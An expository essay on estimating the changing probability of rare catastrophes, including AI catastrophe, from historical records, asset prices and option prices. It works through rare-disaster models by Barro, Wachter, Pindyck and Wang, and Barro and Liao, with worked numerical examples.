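# Estimating the changing probability of rare catastrophes, including AI catastrophe, from market prices, news and other indirect signals

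## The quantity to be estimated and why counting past disasters is not enough

Some catastrophes are so rare that nobody can measure their probability by counting past ones. Examples include world wars, collapses of national output and pandemics that kill a noticeable share of humanity. An AI catastrophe, meaning severe, large-scale harm from AI systems, would be another. The probability of such an event can still change from year to year, and when it does, people with money at stake may buy insurance, sell shares or change how much they save. The words used in newspapers may change too. Since the late 1980s, economists have built models that connect reactions like these to the probability of disaster, and a smaller, newer body of work tries to do the same for AI.

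### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

All these methods try to estimate a hazard rate, which is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use the same quantity to describe the death rate of people who have reached a certain age. The hazard rate may change over time, which causes most of the difficulty in estimating it.

To turn annual hazards into a probability over a longer period, multiply together the chances of getting through each year. With a hazard of h, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, which for small h is very nearly e^(−h). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so for T years:

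P(catastrophe within T years) = 1 − exp[−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)]

A steady hazard of 0.5% a year for 30 years adds up to 0.15, which the formula converts to a cumulative probability of about 14%. A hazard of 0.1% a year for ten years and then 1% a year for twenty adds up to 0.21, which gives about 19%. Somebody who watched only the first decade would think the second case much safer, because its chance of catastrophe in those ten years is about 1%, against 5% in the steady case. Nearly all of its risk lies in the later years. The formula uses only the sum, so quite different histories of the hazard can give the same cumulative probability.

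### What a quiet record can rule out

Suppose the catastrophe has not happened in n years of observation. If the hazard was a constant h per year, the chance of this was about e^(−nh), which falls to 5% when nh is about 3. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis under which the observed data had less than a 5% chance, so the 95% upper bound on the hazard is about 3/n per year.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that did not appear in a trial. If 1,500 patients took a drug and none were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 500. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, the medical literature has discussed the rule since 1975, and regulators now require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not mean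 zero risk, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

For global catastrophes, we have only one world to observe. If a kind of catastrophe, such as another world war, has not happened in the 80 years since the Second World War, the upper bound on its hazard is 3/80, or 3.75% a year. This bound is very weak, because a hazard just below it would mean about two chances in three of a catastrophe within 30 years. Excluding a hazard of 0.5% a year would take 600 years without a catastrophe. The bound is also not an estimate of the hazard. The drug-safety guide notes that when companies use 3/n as the frequency of a side effect nobody has seen, they can make it look more common than it is.

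A record with no events is even less useful for detecting a change in the hazard. If the hazard was 0.1% a year for all 80 years, the chance of seeing no event was 92%. If it was 0.1% for 70 years and then jumped to 1% for the last ten, the chance was 84%. The record is thus only 1.1 times as likely without the jump as with it, which is very weak evidence against a jump. Even if the hazard was zero for 70 years and then 10% a year for ten, the chance of seeing no event was about 35%. The 3.75% limit therefore applies only to the average over the whole period, and this year's hazard could be well above it.

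With a new danger the watching has barely begun. If a technology has been capable of catastrophe for only five years, as one might argue for the more capable AI systems, an exact version of the calculation rules out only hazards above 45% a year. (Nobody could have compiled a record with a human extinction in it either, a survivorship problem that comes up again with the history of market signals.)

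### Severity

A hazard rate must refer to a defined event, and the possible events vary widely in severity. A costly accident, such as a software failure that loses a company a billion dollars and kills nobody, is near the low end. A mass-casualty disaster with thousands of dead is more severe. Economists use "disaster" to mean the next level, a sudden large fall in a country's consumption or output, usually 10% or more; people survive it, and assets still pay something. Events that kill 1% of humanity, then 10%, are more severe again, and the most severe is an extinction-level catastrophe, after which no investor is left to collect or spend a payoff. This ordering is approximate, because a depression can cut output by a fifth with few deaths. Two forecasters who put the chance of "AI catastrophe" at 5% and at 0.1% may not disagree if they have events of different severity in mind.

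More severe catastrophes are rarer, and historical death tolls give a rough estimate of how much rarer. Steinhardt (2023), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, which is an annual frequency of about 2%. Above that threshold, frequency is roughly proportional to one over severity (Zipf's law), so events ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare. The last column below applies the cumulative formula to his frequencies.

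| Share of humanity killed within a decade | Frequency per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 86% |
| 1% | 2% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 5% |

The rule fails at the bottom of the table, where it would predict 20% a year. Steinhardt suggests that lesser catastrophes went unrecorded, or that the true curve has some other shape. There is almost no data to fit at the top. Extrapolating the rule to 100% gives an extinction hazard of 0.02% a year. The same post gives a fossil-record rate of about one extinction per species per million years, or 0.0001% a year. These estimates differ by a factor of 200 only because of the choice of what to count.

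A single event can also be far larger than any before it. Clauset and Woodard (2012) point out in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest terrorist event. The deadliest attack recorded by 2000 was therefore a poor guide to how deadly an attack could be.

Steinhardt looked for changes in the hazard over time and calls his analysis inconclusive. Two statistical tests found no sign that the rate differed between decades from 1500 to 1900, though with so few events they could easily have missed a change. The century from 1850 to 1950 looks much worse, but he suspects this is because records improved. He counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. Better food production may have permanently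 lowered the hazard of famine, but the peace among great powers may be breaking down. In the fossil record, at least, the rate of extinction has varied by a factor of ten.

Years may not be the right unit for measuring exposure to risk. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if risk accumulates with growth, recent decades should have been far more dangerous than earlier ones. Steinhardt doubts that the data fit this pattern but would like somebody to check.

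Counting past disasters cannot confirm his estimate for AI. The historical rate gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and he expects AI to add another ten percentage points. He bases this addition on an analogy with epidemics and armies, because AI systems can likewise copy themselves, adapt and coordinate. The argument may be good, but it is still a judgement, and it accounts for two thirds of the total risk.

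### A hidden hazard and a visible signal

The alternative to counting events is to look for something that moves when the hazard moves. Every such method has the same skeleton. There is a hazard h_t in year t, which nobody can see. There is a signal s_t, which anybody can see, such as an option price, a bond yield or the share of newspaper text about war. An equation links them, and noise gets in the way:

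s_t = f(h_t) + noise

The researcher chooses f, usually from an economic theory, and then solves the equation for the hazard, given the signal. A wrong f gives a wrong estimate however good the data are, and large noise makes quite different hazards hard to distinguish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rise of one percentage point in the annual hazard moves a bond yield by one percentage point, while ordinary economic news moves the same yield by half a point in a typical month. Then one month's yield is not enough to distinguish a hazard of 0.1% from one of 0.4%. If some of the "noise" is a response to a different threat, such as an ordinary recession, averaging over many months will not remove it.

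The blog post *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* quotes an example from the economists Pindyck and Wang. In their model, catastrophic shocks destroy part of the economy's capital at random moments. The average rate of these shocks, λ, is the hidden hazard. The signals include the average return on shares, three measures of how returns scatter around that average, consumption, investment and interest rates. Pindyck and Wang fit the model to averages of US data from 1947 to 2008, which lets them estimate the rate and size of catastrophes without a list of past ones.

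A hazard that changes needs a rule for how it changes. Huang, Jin and Zhou, in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, use a hidden index y that drifts back towards a normal level, takes small random steps and occasionally jumps. A logistic function turns the index into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

An index of −5 means a disaster probability of 0.7% a year, −4 means 1.8%, and 0 means 50%. The index can take any value, while the probability stays between zero and one. The paper estimates the index from historical consumption data and deliberately avoids asset prices, for two reasons. First, prices often follow investors' beliefs, which may be quite different from the actual chance of disaster. Second, if an economist infers the disaster probability from share prices and then uses it to explain share prices, the reasoning is circular and has no independent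 test. Both objections apply to much of the work on market signals.

### From a price to a probability

To see what investors' thoughts do to a price, one needs the basic equation of asset pricing, as Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, derives it. An investor considers buying one more unit of some asset. Paying the price P means consuming a little less today; the asset's uncertain payoff x means consuming a little more later. He keeps buying until the satisfaction he loses today equals the satisfaction he expects to gain. Write u′(c) for marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit of consumption when he already consumes c, and β for his patience. Rearranging gives

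P = E[M × x], with M = β × u′(c later) / u′(c today)

E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors put on a payoff in each possible future. It is high in futures where they would be poor, because a dollar matters more to people who have lost most of their wealth. In the usual version, M equals β times consumption growth raised to the power −γ, where γ is risk aversion, or how strongly people dislike uncertain consumption.

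Suppose investors believe there is a 1% chance of a disaster next year that would cut consumption by 30%, and that consumption will otherwise stay level. Suppose also that γ is 4 and that investors are not impatient, so β is 1. Then M is 1 in the normal future and 0.7 to the power −4, or about 4.2, in the disaster. A contract that pays a dollar only in the disaster costs 0.01 × 4.2, or 4.2 cents, about four times what the odds alone would justify. A certain dollar costs 99 cents for the normal future plus 4.2 cents for the disaster, or about $1.03. People will pay more than a dollar for it because they want savings in case the disaster happens. The safe real interest rate is one divided by the average of M, minus one, which is about −3%.

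Dividing the price of the disaster contract by the price of the sure dollar gives 4.0%. This is the risk-neutral probability, the chance that prices would imply if investors did not mind risk. The investors in the example believe the probability is 1%. The real-world probability, the actual chance of the event, might be 0.3% or 3%, since the calculation does not use it. It affects prices only to the extent that investors have estimated it correctly.

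Inferring the believed probability from the 4.0% requires an assumption about M. An observer who assumes that γ is 4 recovers the 1% belief, but the same price implies a belief of 2% if γ is 2 and about 0.5% if γ is 6. Nobody observes γ directly, and the size of the fall in consumption is also a guess. The models of Robert Barro and Jessica Wachter, described next, are largely attempts to determine these numbers.

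Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), in *Market-Based Probabilities*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, recommend that policymakers use risk-neutral probabilities without removing the effect of risk aversion. They reason that a household may pay a lot to insure against a flood it thinks very unlikely, and that a government acting on its behalf should give the flood the same extra weight. They also find the phrase "true probability" unclear. Their position is sensible for deciding whether to build a dam, but anyone who wants to know how likely the flood is has to remove the extra weight. D'Amico, who had analysed market forecasts of interest rates for the Chicago Fed, told the news service MNI that people should not take raw quotes "at face value", because they mix expectations with a risk premium.

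Feldman and colleagues also admit that very few people trade the options that would pay out in extreme outcomes. The bank therefore extrapolates the far end of the distribution, which is usually the part policymakers care about most.

The method has a harder limit for extinction, the most severe catastrophe. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out has no buyer at any price, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar. Its price is zero whether the hazard is 0.001% or 10% a year. If markets carry any information about extinction risk, it has to be in what people do with their money beforehand.

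## How rare-disaster models link a probability to asset prices

In data from Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), shares in the G7 countries returned an average of 8.7% a year after inflation from 1954 to 2004, while government bills, which are safe short-term debt, returned 1.7%. This gap of seven percentage points is called the equity premium. Shares are riskier than bills, so some premium makes sense, but Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed in 1985 that ordinary risk could explain hardly any of it.

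In the model they used, consumption grows steadily apart from small random variations with a standard deviation of σ, and the premium is γσ², where γ is again risk aversion. In rich countries since 1954, σ has been about 2% a year. Finance economists usually put γ between 2 and 5, and a value of 4 gives a premium of 0.16 percentage points. To get seven points, γ would have to be 175, and this mismatch is called the equity premium puzzle. For a person that averse to risk, a 1% drop in consumption would make an extra dollar nearly six times as valuable.

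Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors might fear something like another Great Depression. A small chance of a very large loss could produce a large premium with ordinary risk aversion, even over decades in which the loss never came. Most economists were not persuaded. Barro thinks this was mainly because they believed Rietz's explanation needed disasters larger and more frequent than real ones, so Barro counted the real ones. In 35 countries over the twentieth century, he found 60 falls in output per person of 15% or more, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. That is a rate of 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29% and the worst was 64%.

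### Barro's two formulas

In Barro's model, a disaster arrives with probability p each year and destroys a fraction b of consumption. Stocks lose the same fraction of their value, because dividends come out of the same output. The stochastic discount factor rises to (1 − b)^(−γ) times its normal level. If b is 0.4 and risk aversion γ is 4, a dollar after the disaster is worth about 7.7 times as much to investors as a dollar in a normal year.

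A shareholder therefore expects to lose p × b a year to disasters on average, but the losses come when dollars matter most. Weighted accordingly, they amount to p × b × (1 − b)^(−γ). The premium has to cover the difference. For a safe asset the effect runs the other way and lowers the interest rate, as it did for the sure dollar in the earlier example. Write ρ for impatience and g for growth in years without a disaster, and let E average over the possible disaster sizes. If government bills always pay in full, Barro's formulas are:

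Safe real interest rate = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p × E[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

Equity premium = γσ² + p × E[b × ((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)]

With b at 0.4 and γ at 4, the last bracket is 0.4 × 6.7, or about 2.7. A disaster probability of 1% a year thus adds 2.7 percentage points to the premium, and 2% adds 5.4. The same 1% lowers the safe rate by 6.7 points. (These formulas need survivors, so extinction needs a separate treatment through interest rates.)

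Barro makes two adjustments before comparing the model with data. The first allows for wartime inflation, which often wipes out much of the value of government bills. He judges that this happened in 25 of his 60 disasters, so he assumes that in a disaster bills have a 40% chance of losing as much as shares do, which cuts the disaster part of the premium by 40%. The second allows for company borrowing, which makes shares riskier and multiplies the premium by about 1.5. With γ at 4, p at 1.7% and the historical spread of disaster sizes, the premium comes to 5.4 percentage points, fairly close to the observed seven. The expected return on bills drops from an implausible 12.7% without disasters to 3.5%, which is still higher than bills have actually paid.

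In Barro's model, most of the observed premium is payment for bearing disaster risk. Looking only at years without a disaster adds about 0.4 percentage points, so little of the premium arises because the countries with good data happened to escape disaster.

### One premium, many probabilities

Barro takes p from history and checks that the formula gives roughly the right premium. Estimating p from the premium means running the formula backwards, and the result depends heavily on γ and b. If γ is 3 instead of 4, the same 2.7-point premium implies a disaster probability of about 1.85% instead of 1%. The table shows the p that produces a disaster premium of 2.7 points under different assumptions, with no default on bills and no company debt.

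| Risk aversion γ | Disaster destroys 25% | Disaster destroys 40% | Disaster destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 1.85% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

All nine combinations fit the premium equally well, yet the highest probability is almost 40 times the lowest. None of the values of γ is unusual. Prices therefore determine only a combination of probability, severity and risk aversion, not the probability alone.

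The safe interest rate gives a second equation, but this is still not enough to determine p. If all disasters have the same size, the disaster part of the premium is exactly b times the amount by which disaster risk lowers the safe rate. Knowing both would therefore reveal b, but not p and γ separately. With b at 0.4, for example, the rate falls by 6.7 points whether γ is 4 and p is 1% or γ is 3 and p is 1.85%. Nobody can observe this fall either, because that would require knowing what the rate would be in a world without disasters. In Barro's formula that rate depends on impatience, which is also unobserved.

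Disasters vary in size, and the worst ones dominate the average because the weight on a dollar rises steeply as losses grow. Barro calculates that, with γ at 4 and allowing for company debt and default on bills, p must be 2.2% to explain the full seven-point premium under the historical mix of sizes. It would be 1.0% if every disaster destroyed half of output, and 13.9% if every disaster destroyed a quarter. The results also depend on how disasters are measured. Comparing output with where normal growth would have taken it raises the average loss from 29% to 35%, and the premium before company debt from 3.6 to 6.4 points. Spreading each disaster over three to five years then removes most of that increase.

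More signals can help if they respond differently to the unknowns. Share options, for instance, pay out after falls of a particular size, so their prices are more informative about severity than the premium is.

### Letting the hazard move

A model with a constant p can't track a changing hazard, and it also doesn't fit the stock market. If p never changes, neither does the ratio of share prices to earnings, and share prices vary only as much as output does. In Barro's model, this means a standard deviation of about 5% a year in a period with a typical number of disasters and 2% in a calm one. The actual figure is about 23%. Barro suggests that p itself varies, and calculates that a typical change of only a third of a percentage point a year would be enough to explain the movement in price-earnings ratios.

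Share prices in his model move in the wrong direction. When he raises p from 1.7% to 2.5%, the price-earnings ratio rises from 19.6 to 37.0, so share prices almost double when a disaster becomes more likely. In the earlier example, with b at 0.4 and γ at 4, one extra percentage point of p raises the premium by 2.7 points and lowers expected dividend growth by 0.4 points, and both changes push share prices down. But the safe rate falls by 6.7 points, because people who fear a disaster want to save more, and this pushes share prices up by more. In *Variable Rare Disasters*, Gabaix calls this an anomaly of the standard model, and it makes the model a poor guide to interpreting a stock market crash.

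Wachter (2008), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, corrects the direction. Her hazard, λ, follows the equation

dλ = κ(λ̄ − λ)dt + σ_λ√λ dB

The first term pulls λ back towards its long-run average λ̄, at a speed set by κ. The second adds random shocks, and the square root makes them larger when λ is high. λ is therefore low most of the time, with occasional periods when a disaster is quite likely. Wachter sets λ̄ at 3.55% a year, based on historical falls in consumption.

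In Barro's model, γ measures both dislike of risk and reluctance to let consumption vary from year to year, and this reluctance is what makes the safe rate fall so far. Wachter instead uses recursive preferences, a form of utility with a separate parameter for each. In her model, an extra percentage point of hazard lowers the safe rate by b × (1 − b)^(−γ) points, which is 3.1 in the running example instead of 6.7. She also assumes that dividends fall by more than consumption. If consumption drops to 0.6 of its old level and dividends to 0.6 squared, or 0.36, the extra point of hazard raises the premium by 4.3 points and lowers expected dividend growth by 0.6. Together these outweigh the lower safe rate, so share prices fall when the danger rises.

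Wachter's model also contains a premium that Barro's lacks. Shareholders lose money whenever the probability of disaster rises, even if no disaster follows, and they want compensation for that risk too. In her calibration this premium is large, so if she is right, anyone who puts the whole equity premium into Barro's formula will overestimate the probability of disaster.

Her model has only one state variable, λ, which she admits is unrealistic. Share prices and the safe interest rate both depend only on λ, so they should always move together, but in practice they don't. She suggests adding several kinds of disaster with separate hazards, some worse for dividends than others. That would probably be more realistic, but researchers would then have to estimate several hidden hazards from the same few prices.

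For some threats, it is unclear even whether a higher probability raises or lowers interest rates. In 1988 Mehra and Prescott objected to Rietz that the chance of nuclear war must have been higher before the Cuban missile crisis than after it, yet real interest rates had not moved as his theory predicted. Barro replies that a nuclear war would probably also destroy the value of government bills. If people fear this, they demand a higher return on bills, which counteracts the downward pressure on returns from their wish to save. In his calibration, when the probability of disaster, p, rises from 1.7% to 1.8%, the expected return on bills still falls unless the chance of default in a disaster rises from 40% to 49% or more. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because a steady interest rate is now compatible with a large rise in p.

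Gabaix lets the damage vary as well as the probability. He writes F for the share of an asset's dividend that survives a disaster, and defines the asset's resilience as

H = p × E[(1 − b)^(−γ) × F − 1]

Assets with higher resilience have higher prices. In the running example, an asset that would keep half of its dividend in a disaster with a 2% chance has the same resilience as one that would keep 38% in a disaster with a 3% chance. Investors would therefore price the asset the same in both cases, and its price alone could not show which one they expected. Comparing it with an asset that pays in full whether or not a disaster happens would help, because that asset's price depends on p but not on F.

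When Gabaix fits his model to data, he holds the probability of disaster constant, as Wachter points out, and explains volatile share prices by changes in how badly shares would do in a disaster. Wachter explains them by changes in the probability. A fall in the stock market could therefore mean that investors think a disaster has become more likely, or that they expect shares to suffer more in one. Gabaix recommends recursive preferences for studying changes in the probability itself.

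François Gourio's 2012 model adds investment. When the probability of disaster rises in the model, firms invest less and output falls, even if no disaster follows. A fall in investment is therefore another possible sign that the probability has risen, although firms also cut investment for many ordinary reasons.

### Recoveries

The models described so far treat the damage as permanent, but economies often recover after a war or a depression. Using more than a century of consumption data for 24 countries, Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2013) estimate that disasters unfold over several years and that about half of the fall in consumption is later reversed. The resulting premium from disaster risk is still sizeable, but much smaller than in models with permanent losses.

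In a simplified calculation, a partial recovery raises the disaster probability implied by a given premium. Suppose consumption drops by 40% and soon recovers half of the loss. A share is a claim on many years of dividends, so its value might fall by closer to 20% than 40%. If a dollar at the worst moment still counts 7.7 times as much as usual, each percentage point of p adds 1.3 points to the premium instead of 2.7. A premium of 2.7 points would then imply a disaster probability of 2%, twice the earlier figure.

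People in the middle of a disaster who expect a recovery may want to borrow against it, which raises interest rates and drives share prices down further. In earlier work, Gourio found that recoveries can either raise or lower the equity premium, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption between years. Nobody observes this willingness directly, and published estimates of it range from about zero to two.

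### How the assumed tail decides the answer

Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, do run the calculation backwards. Theirs is the estimate that Robin Hanson quotes in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*. Shocks of all sizes arrive at a rate of λ = 0.734 a year, or about one every 16 months, and destroy 4% of the country's capital on average. A second number, α = 23.17, controls how quickly larger shocks become rarer:

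Annual rate of losses of L or more = 0.734 × (1 − L)^23.17

This gives a 1.7% annual probability of a loss of 15% or more, and so a 57% chance of at least one such loss in 50 years. The annual figure matches the rate from Barro's count of historical disasters, which is encouraging because the two methods share no data.

The match does not extend to larger losses. For a loss of half the capital stock, the formula gives a probability of about 8 in 100 million a year, or one every 13 million years. Robert Barro and Tao Jin fitted the same kind of curve to historical falls in consumption of 10% or more and found an α of 6.27. In the table below, both curves start at 1.7% a year for a 15% loss and differ only in α.

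| Loss of at least | α = 23.17 (stock returns) | α = 6.27 (historical disasters) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 25% | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| 35% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.000008% | 0.06% |

In the last row the two differ by a factor of nearly 8,000. Pindyck and Wang describe their loss distribution as surprisingly close to Barro and Jin's, comparing an average loss of 13.7% in their own model with about 14% for Barro and Jin. But the 13.7% counts only shocks of 10% or more, while the 14% comes from a formula that also includes smaller shocks. With the 10% cut-off applied to both, Barro and Jin's α implies an average loss of about 22%.

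The monthly returns on US shares from 1947 to 2008 contain no catastrophe of the kind in question, so Pindyck and Wang infer the value of α, 23.17, from the variance, skewness (how far returns lean towards losses) and excess kurtosis (how much more often extreme returns occur than under a normal curve) of ordinary returns. Their equations imply that α equals four times the size of the skewness, divided by the excess kurtosis and by the standard deviation. If the kurtosis had been 20% higher, α would be 19.3 and λ would be 0.43. The chance of a 15% loss would rise only from 1.7% to 1.8% a year, but the chance of a 50% loss would be eight times as high. A few unusual months could easily change the kurtosis by that much.

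The inference also requires share prices to move one for one with the capital stock. The stock market lost about a fifth of its value in October 1987, which under this assumption means that a fifth of the country's capital was destroyed, although factories and workers were as productive as before. In Wachter's model, share prices can fall this much just because investors think a disaster has become more likely.

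Insurance against more severe losses also costs more relative to its expected payout. Pindyck and Wang calculate that a contract covering losses of 10% or more costs 1.7 times its expected payout, while one covering losses of 40% or more costs 5.6 times. Using a single factor, estimated from moderate losses, to convert risk-neutral probabilities to believed ones would therefore greatly overstate the probability of extreme losses.

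Historical data suggest that Pindyck and Wang's formula understates the probability of the largest disasters. It implies fewer than one fall in output of 45% or more per million country-years, whereas Barro's data include ten, or one per 350 country-years. But all ten happened around the Second World War, and none in the United States, so the evidence for a higher probability comes largely from one global event.

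## Disaster probabilities from option prices

Pindyck and Wang inferred the chance of a huge loss from the shape of ordinary monthly returns. Put options give more direct evidence because they pay only when prices fall, and buyers and sellers must agree on a price for that protection even in years without a crash. A put is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and an investor owns a three-month put with a strike of 60. The put pays 15 if the index ends at 45, and nothing if it ends at 60 or above.

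The put works like home insurance with a large deductible. The buyer pays a small premium and collects only after a disaster. Traders call such a put far out of the money. Ordinary price movements almost never lower a stock market by 40% in three months, so nearly all of the put's value comes from the chance of a crash.

### A distribution from many strikes

The price of a single put could reflect either a likely small payout or an unlikely large one. But puts with many different strikes trade at the same time, and Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 how to calculate the whole risk-neutral distribution from their prices.

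Suppose a trader buys a put with a strike of 61 and sells one with a strike of 60. If the index ends below 60, the pair pays one dollar, and if it ends above 61, the pair pays nothing. If we ignore three months' interest, the cost of the pair in dollars is the risk-neutral probability that the index ends below about 60. If the puts cost 36 and 32 cents, the pair costs 4 cents and the probability is 4%. If puts with strikes of 51 and 50 cost 11 and 10 cents, the probability of ending below about 50 is 1%, so the probability of ending between about 50 and 60 is 3%. More generally, the slope of the put price with respect to the strike gives the probability of ending below that strike, and the rate at which the slope changes gives the probability density.

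This step needs no theory of how people feel about risk. The next one does.

### Removing the weight on bad outcomes

For a disaster of one fixed size, Backus, Chernov and Martin (2009), in *Disasters implied by equity index options*, give an exact conversion. Write p for the probability that investors believe in, which is the real-world probability if they are right, q for the risk-neutral probability, and w for the weight on a dollar in the disaster relative to a normal year:

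q = p × w / (1 − p + p × w), with w = (1 − b)^(−γ)

In the running example, b is 0.4 and γ is 4, so w is about 7.7. A 1% chance of disaster then gives a risk-neutral probability of 0.077 divided by 1.067, or about 7.2%. The formula for recovering p from q is p = q / (q + w × (1 − q)). The table shows the p implied by the same risk-neutral 7.2% under other assumptions.

| Risk aversion γ | Consumption falls 25% | Consumption falls 40% | Consumption falls 50% |
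|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The highest entry is about nine times the lowest. That is a wide range, but much narrower than the nearly 40-fold range the equity premium allowed under the same assumptions.

The strike specifies a fall in share prices, while w depends on a fall in consumption. If shares lost 40% but consumption only 5%, as might happen in a purely financial panic, w would be 1.2 and the same 7.2% would imply a probability of 6%. Anyone who uses options to estimate the chance of an economic disaster therefore has to assume how closely the two falls are related.

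### Barro and Liao's monthly series

Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, assume that shares and consumption fall by the same fraction, b, in a disaster. They measure the size of a disaster by z = 1/(1 − b), the ratio of normal consumption to disaster consumption, and assume that sizes follow a power law, so a disaster exceeds size z with probability (z/z₀)^(−α). They set the threshold z₀ at 1.1, so a disaster is any fall of more than about 9%.

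Take a put that expires in T years, with a strike equal to a fraction ε of today's index. After a disaster large enough to matter, it pays ε − 1/z per dollar of index. Multiply that by the weight z^γ, average over all disaster sizes, and multiply by p × T, the chance of a disaster before the put expires. The result is

Put price / index = p × T × ε^(1+α−γ) × α z₀^α / [(α − γ)(1 + α − γ)]

The formula ignores ordinary price movements and the chance of two disasters, so Barro and Liao use it only for strikes at or below 90% of the index and for maturities up to six months. It also requires α to be larger than γ, because otherwise the worst disasters carry so much weight that the put price is infinite.

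The formula makes two predictions that do not depend on p. First, the put price should be proportional to the time to expiry, because a disaster is twice as likely in two months as in one. Ordinary price movements instead make the put price proportional to the square root of time. Across seven stock indices, the estimated exponent on time is 0.96 for puts far out of the money and 0.50 for puts with a strike at the current price, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5. Second, the exponent on the strike should be constant. Barro and Liao estimate it at 4.55, which determines the difference between α and γ but not either one alone. With γ between 3 and 4, α would be roughly 6.5 to 7.5, close to the 6.3 that Barro and Jin estimated from historical falls in consumption.

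A put can also gain value without a disaster if investors become frightened and share prices drop. Barro and Liao add a second term for this, with a constant probability of sudden alarm. With γ = 3 and α = 6.7, about what they use for the United States, and a disaster probability p of 6% a year, a three-month put with a strike of 80 on an index of 100 should cost about 38 cents for disasters and another 10 cents for alarms. Without the second term, the estimated p would be too high, especially for puts with strikes near 90, which would have a positive price even if p were zero.

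Their main data are a large securities dealer's month-end quotes, from August 1994 to June 2018 for the United States and for shorter periods for Britain, Germany, the eurozone, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. There are twenty puts per index each month, with five strikes from 50% to 90% and four maturities from 30 to 180 days. A regression estimates a level of put prices for each month, and dividing that level by the constants in the formula gives a disaster probability.

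For the United States, the average is 6.2% a year. The series jumps in crises and then sinks back towards a level near zero. With a month-to-month persistence of 0.88, half of a jump disappears in five or six months (Barro and Liao say about eight). It reached 29% in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, and 42% in October and November 2008, after the failure of Lehman Brothers. Huang and colleagues cite the same 42% peak. Older and poorer data put October 1987 at 135% a year. That is possible for a hazard rate, and over a single month it means a chance of about 11%. (A footnote in the paper gives 89%, but that is the chance of getting through the month without a disaster.)

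### What 42% could mean

A hazard of 42% a year would give a 34% chance of disaster if it lasted a full year. It did not last that long, and Barro and Liao put the chance of at least one US disaster in 2008–2010 at 36%. Most of this probability is for disasters near the threshold size. Under their power law, with α at 6.7, the peak hazard was about 12% a year for a fall in consumption of 25% or more, and 2.6% a year for a fall of 40% or more.

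No such disaster happened, but that doesn't refute the estimate, since an event with a 36% chance usually doesn't happen. For the whole period from 1994 to 2018, the series implies only a 22% chance that the United States would avoid such a disaster. If every monthly figure were half as large, that chance would be 47%, so the absence of a disaster is about twice as likely under the lower figures. The other countries also avoided disaster, but they add little independent evidence because their estimated probabilities rise and fall almost together, with an average correlation of 0.89.

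A more serious doubt is whether risk aversion stays constant. Barro and Liao hold γ and α fixed, so they treat every change in put prices as a change in p, though they acknowledge that either parameter might change. Suppose γ rose from 3 to 5 in the panic while α stayed at 6.7. By their formula, the disaster part of the price of a put with a strike of 80% would be about six times as high with no change in p. The 2008 peak would then correspond to a disaster probability of around 7%, close to the average.

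The pattern of option prices across strikes could reveal a change in risk aversion, because higher risk aversion raises the prices of the most extreme puts the most. When Barro and Liao split the US data into four periods of five to nine years, the exponent on the strike varied between 4.0 and 6.3. Raising risk aversion, γ, to 5 would lower the exponent to 2.7. The estimates therefore rule out a long-lasting rise of that size, but not one that lasted a few months during a crisis.

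The estimated probability also rose after the 1987 crash. It averaged 0.4% a year before the crash, 2.9% from late 1988 to 1994 and 7.0% after that, although the data source changed in 1994. The first increase probably reflects traders learning to charge more for crash insurance, rather than a sevenfold rise in the American economy's risk of disaster.

The series contains some information about the economy. When p rises by one percentage point, growth over the following year is about 0.2 points lower in the worst tenth of outcomes, with no clear change in average growth. It is reasonable to conclude that the danger was well above normal in late 2008, but the 42% figure assumes that γ stayed at 3.

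### Large payments, small disasters

In two 2011 papers, Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov combined option prices with share prices recorded many times a day to study the payment that investors demand for bearing the risk of sudden large price moves. According to Barro and Liao, Bollerslev and Todorov found that this payment makes up a large part of the equity premium and around three quarters of the variance risk premium, the extra amount that investors pay for protection against volatile markets.

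However, investors can pay a lot even when they think a disaster is unlikely. In the earlier example, they thought the chance was 1% but paid as if it were 7.2%.

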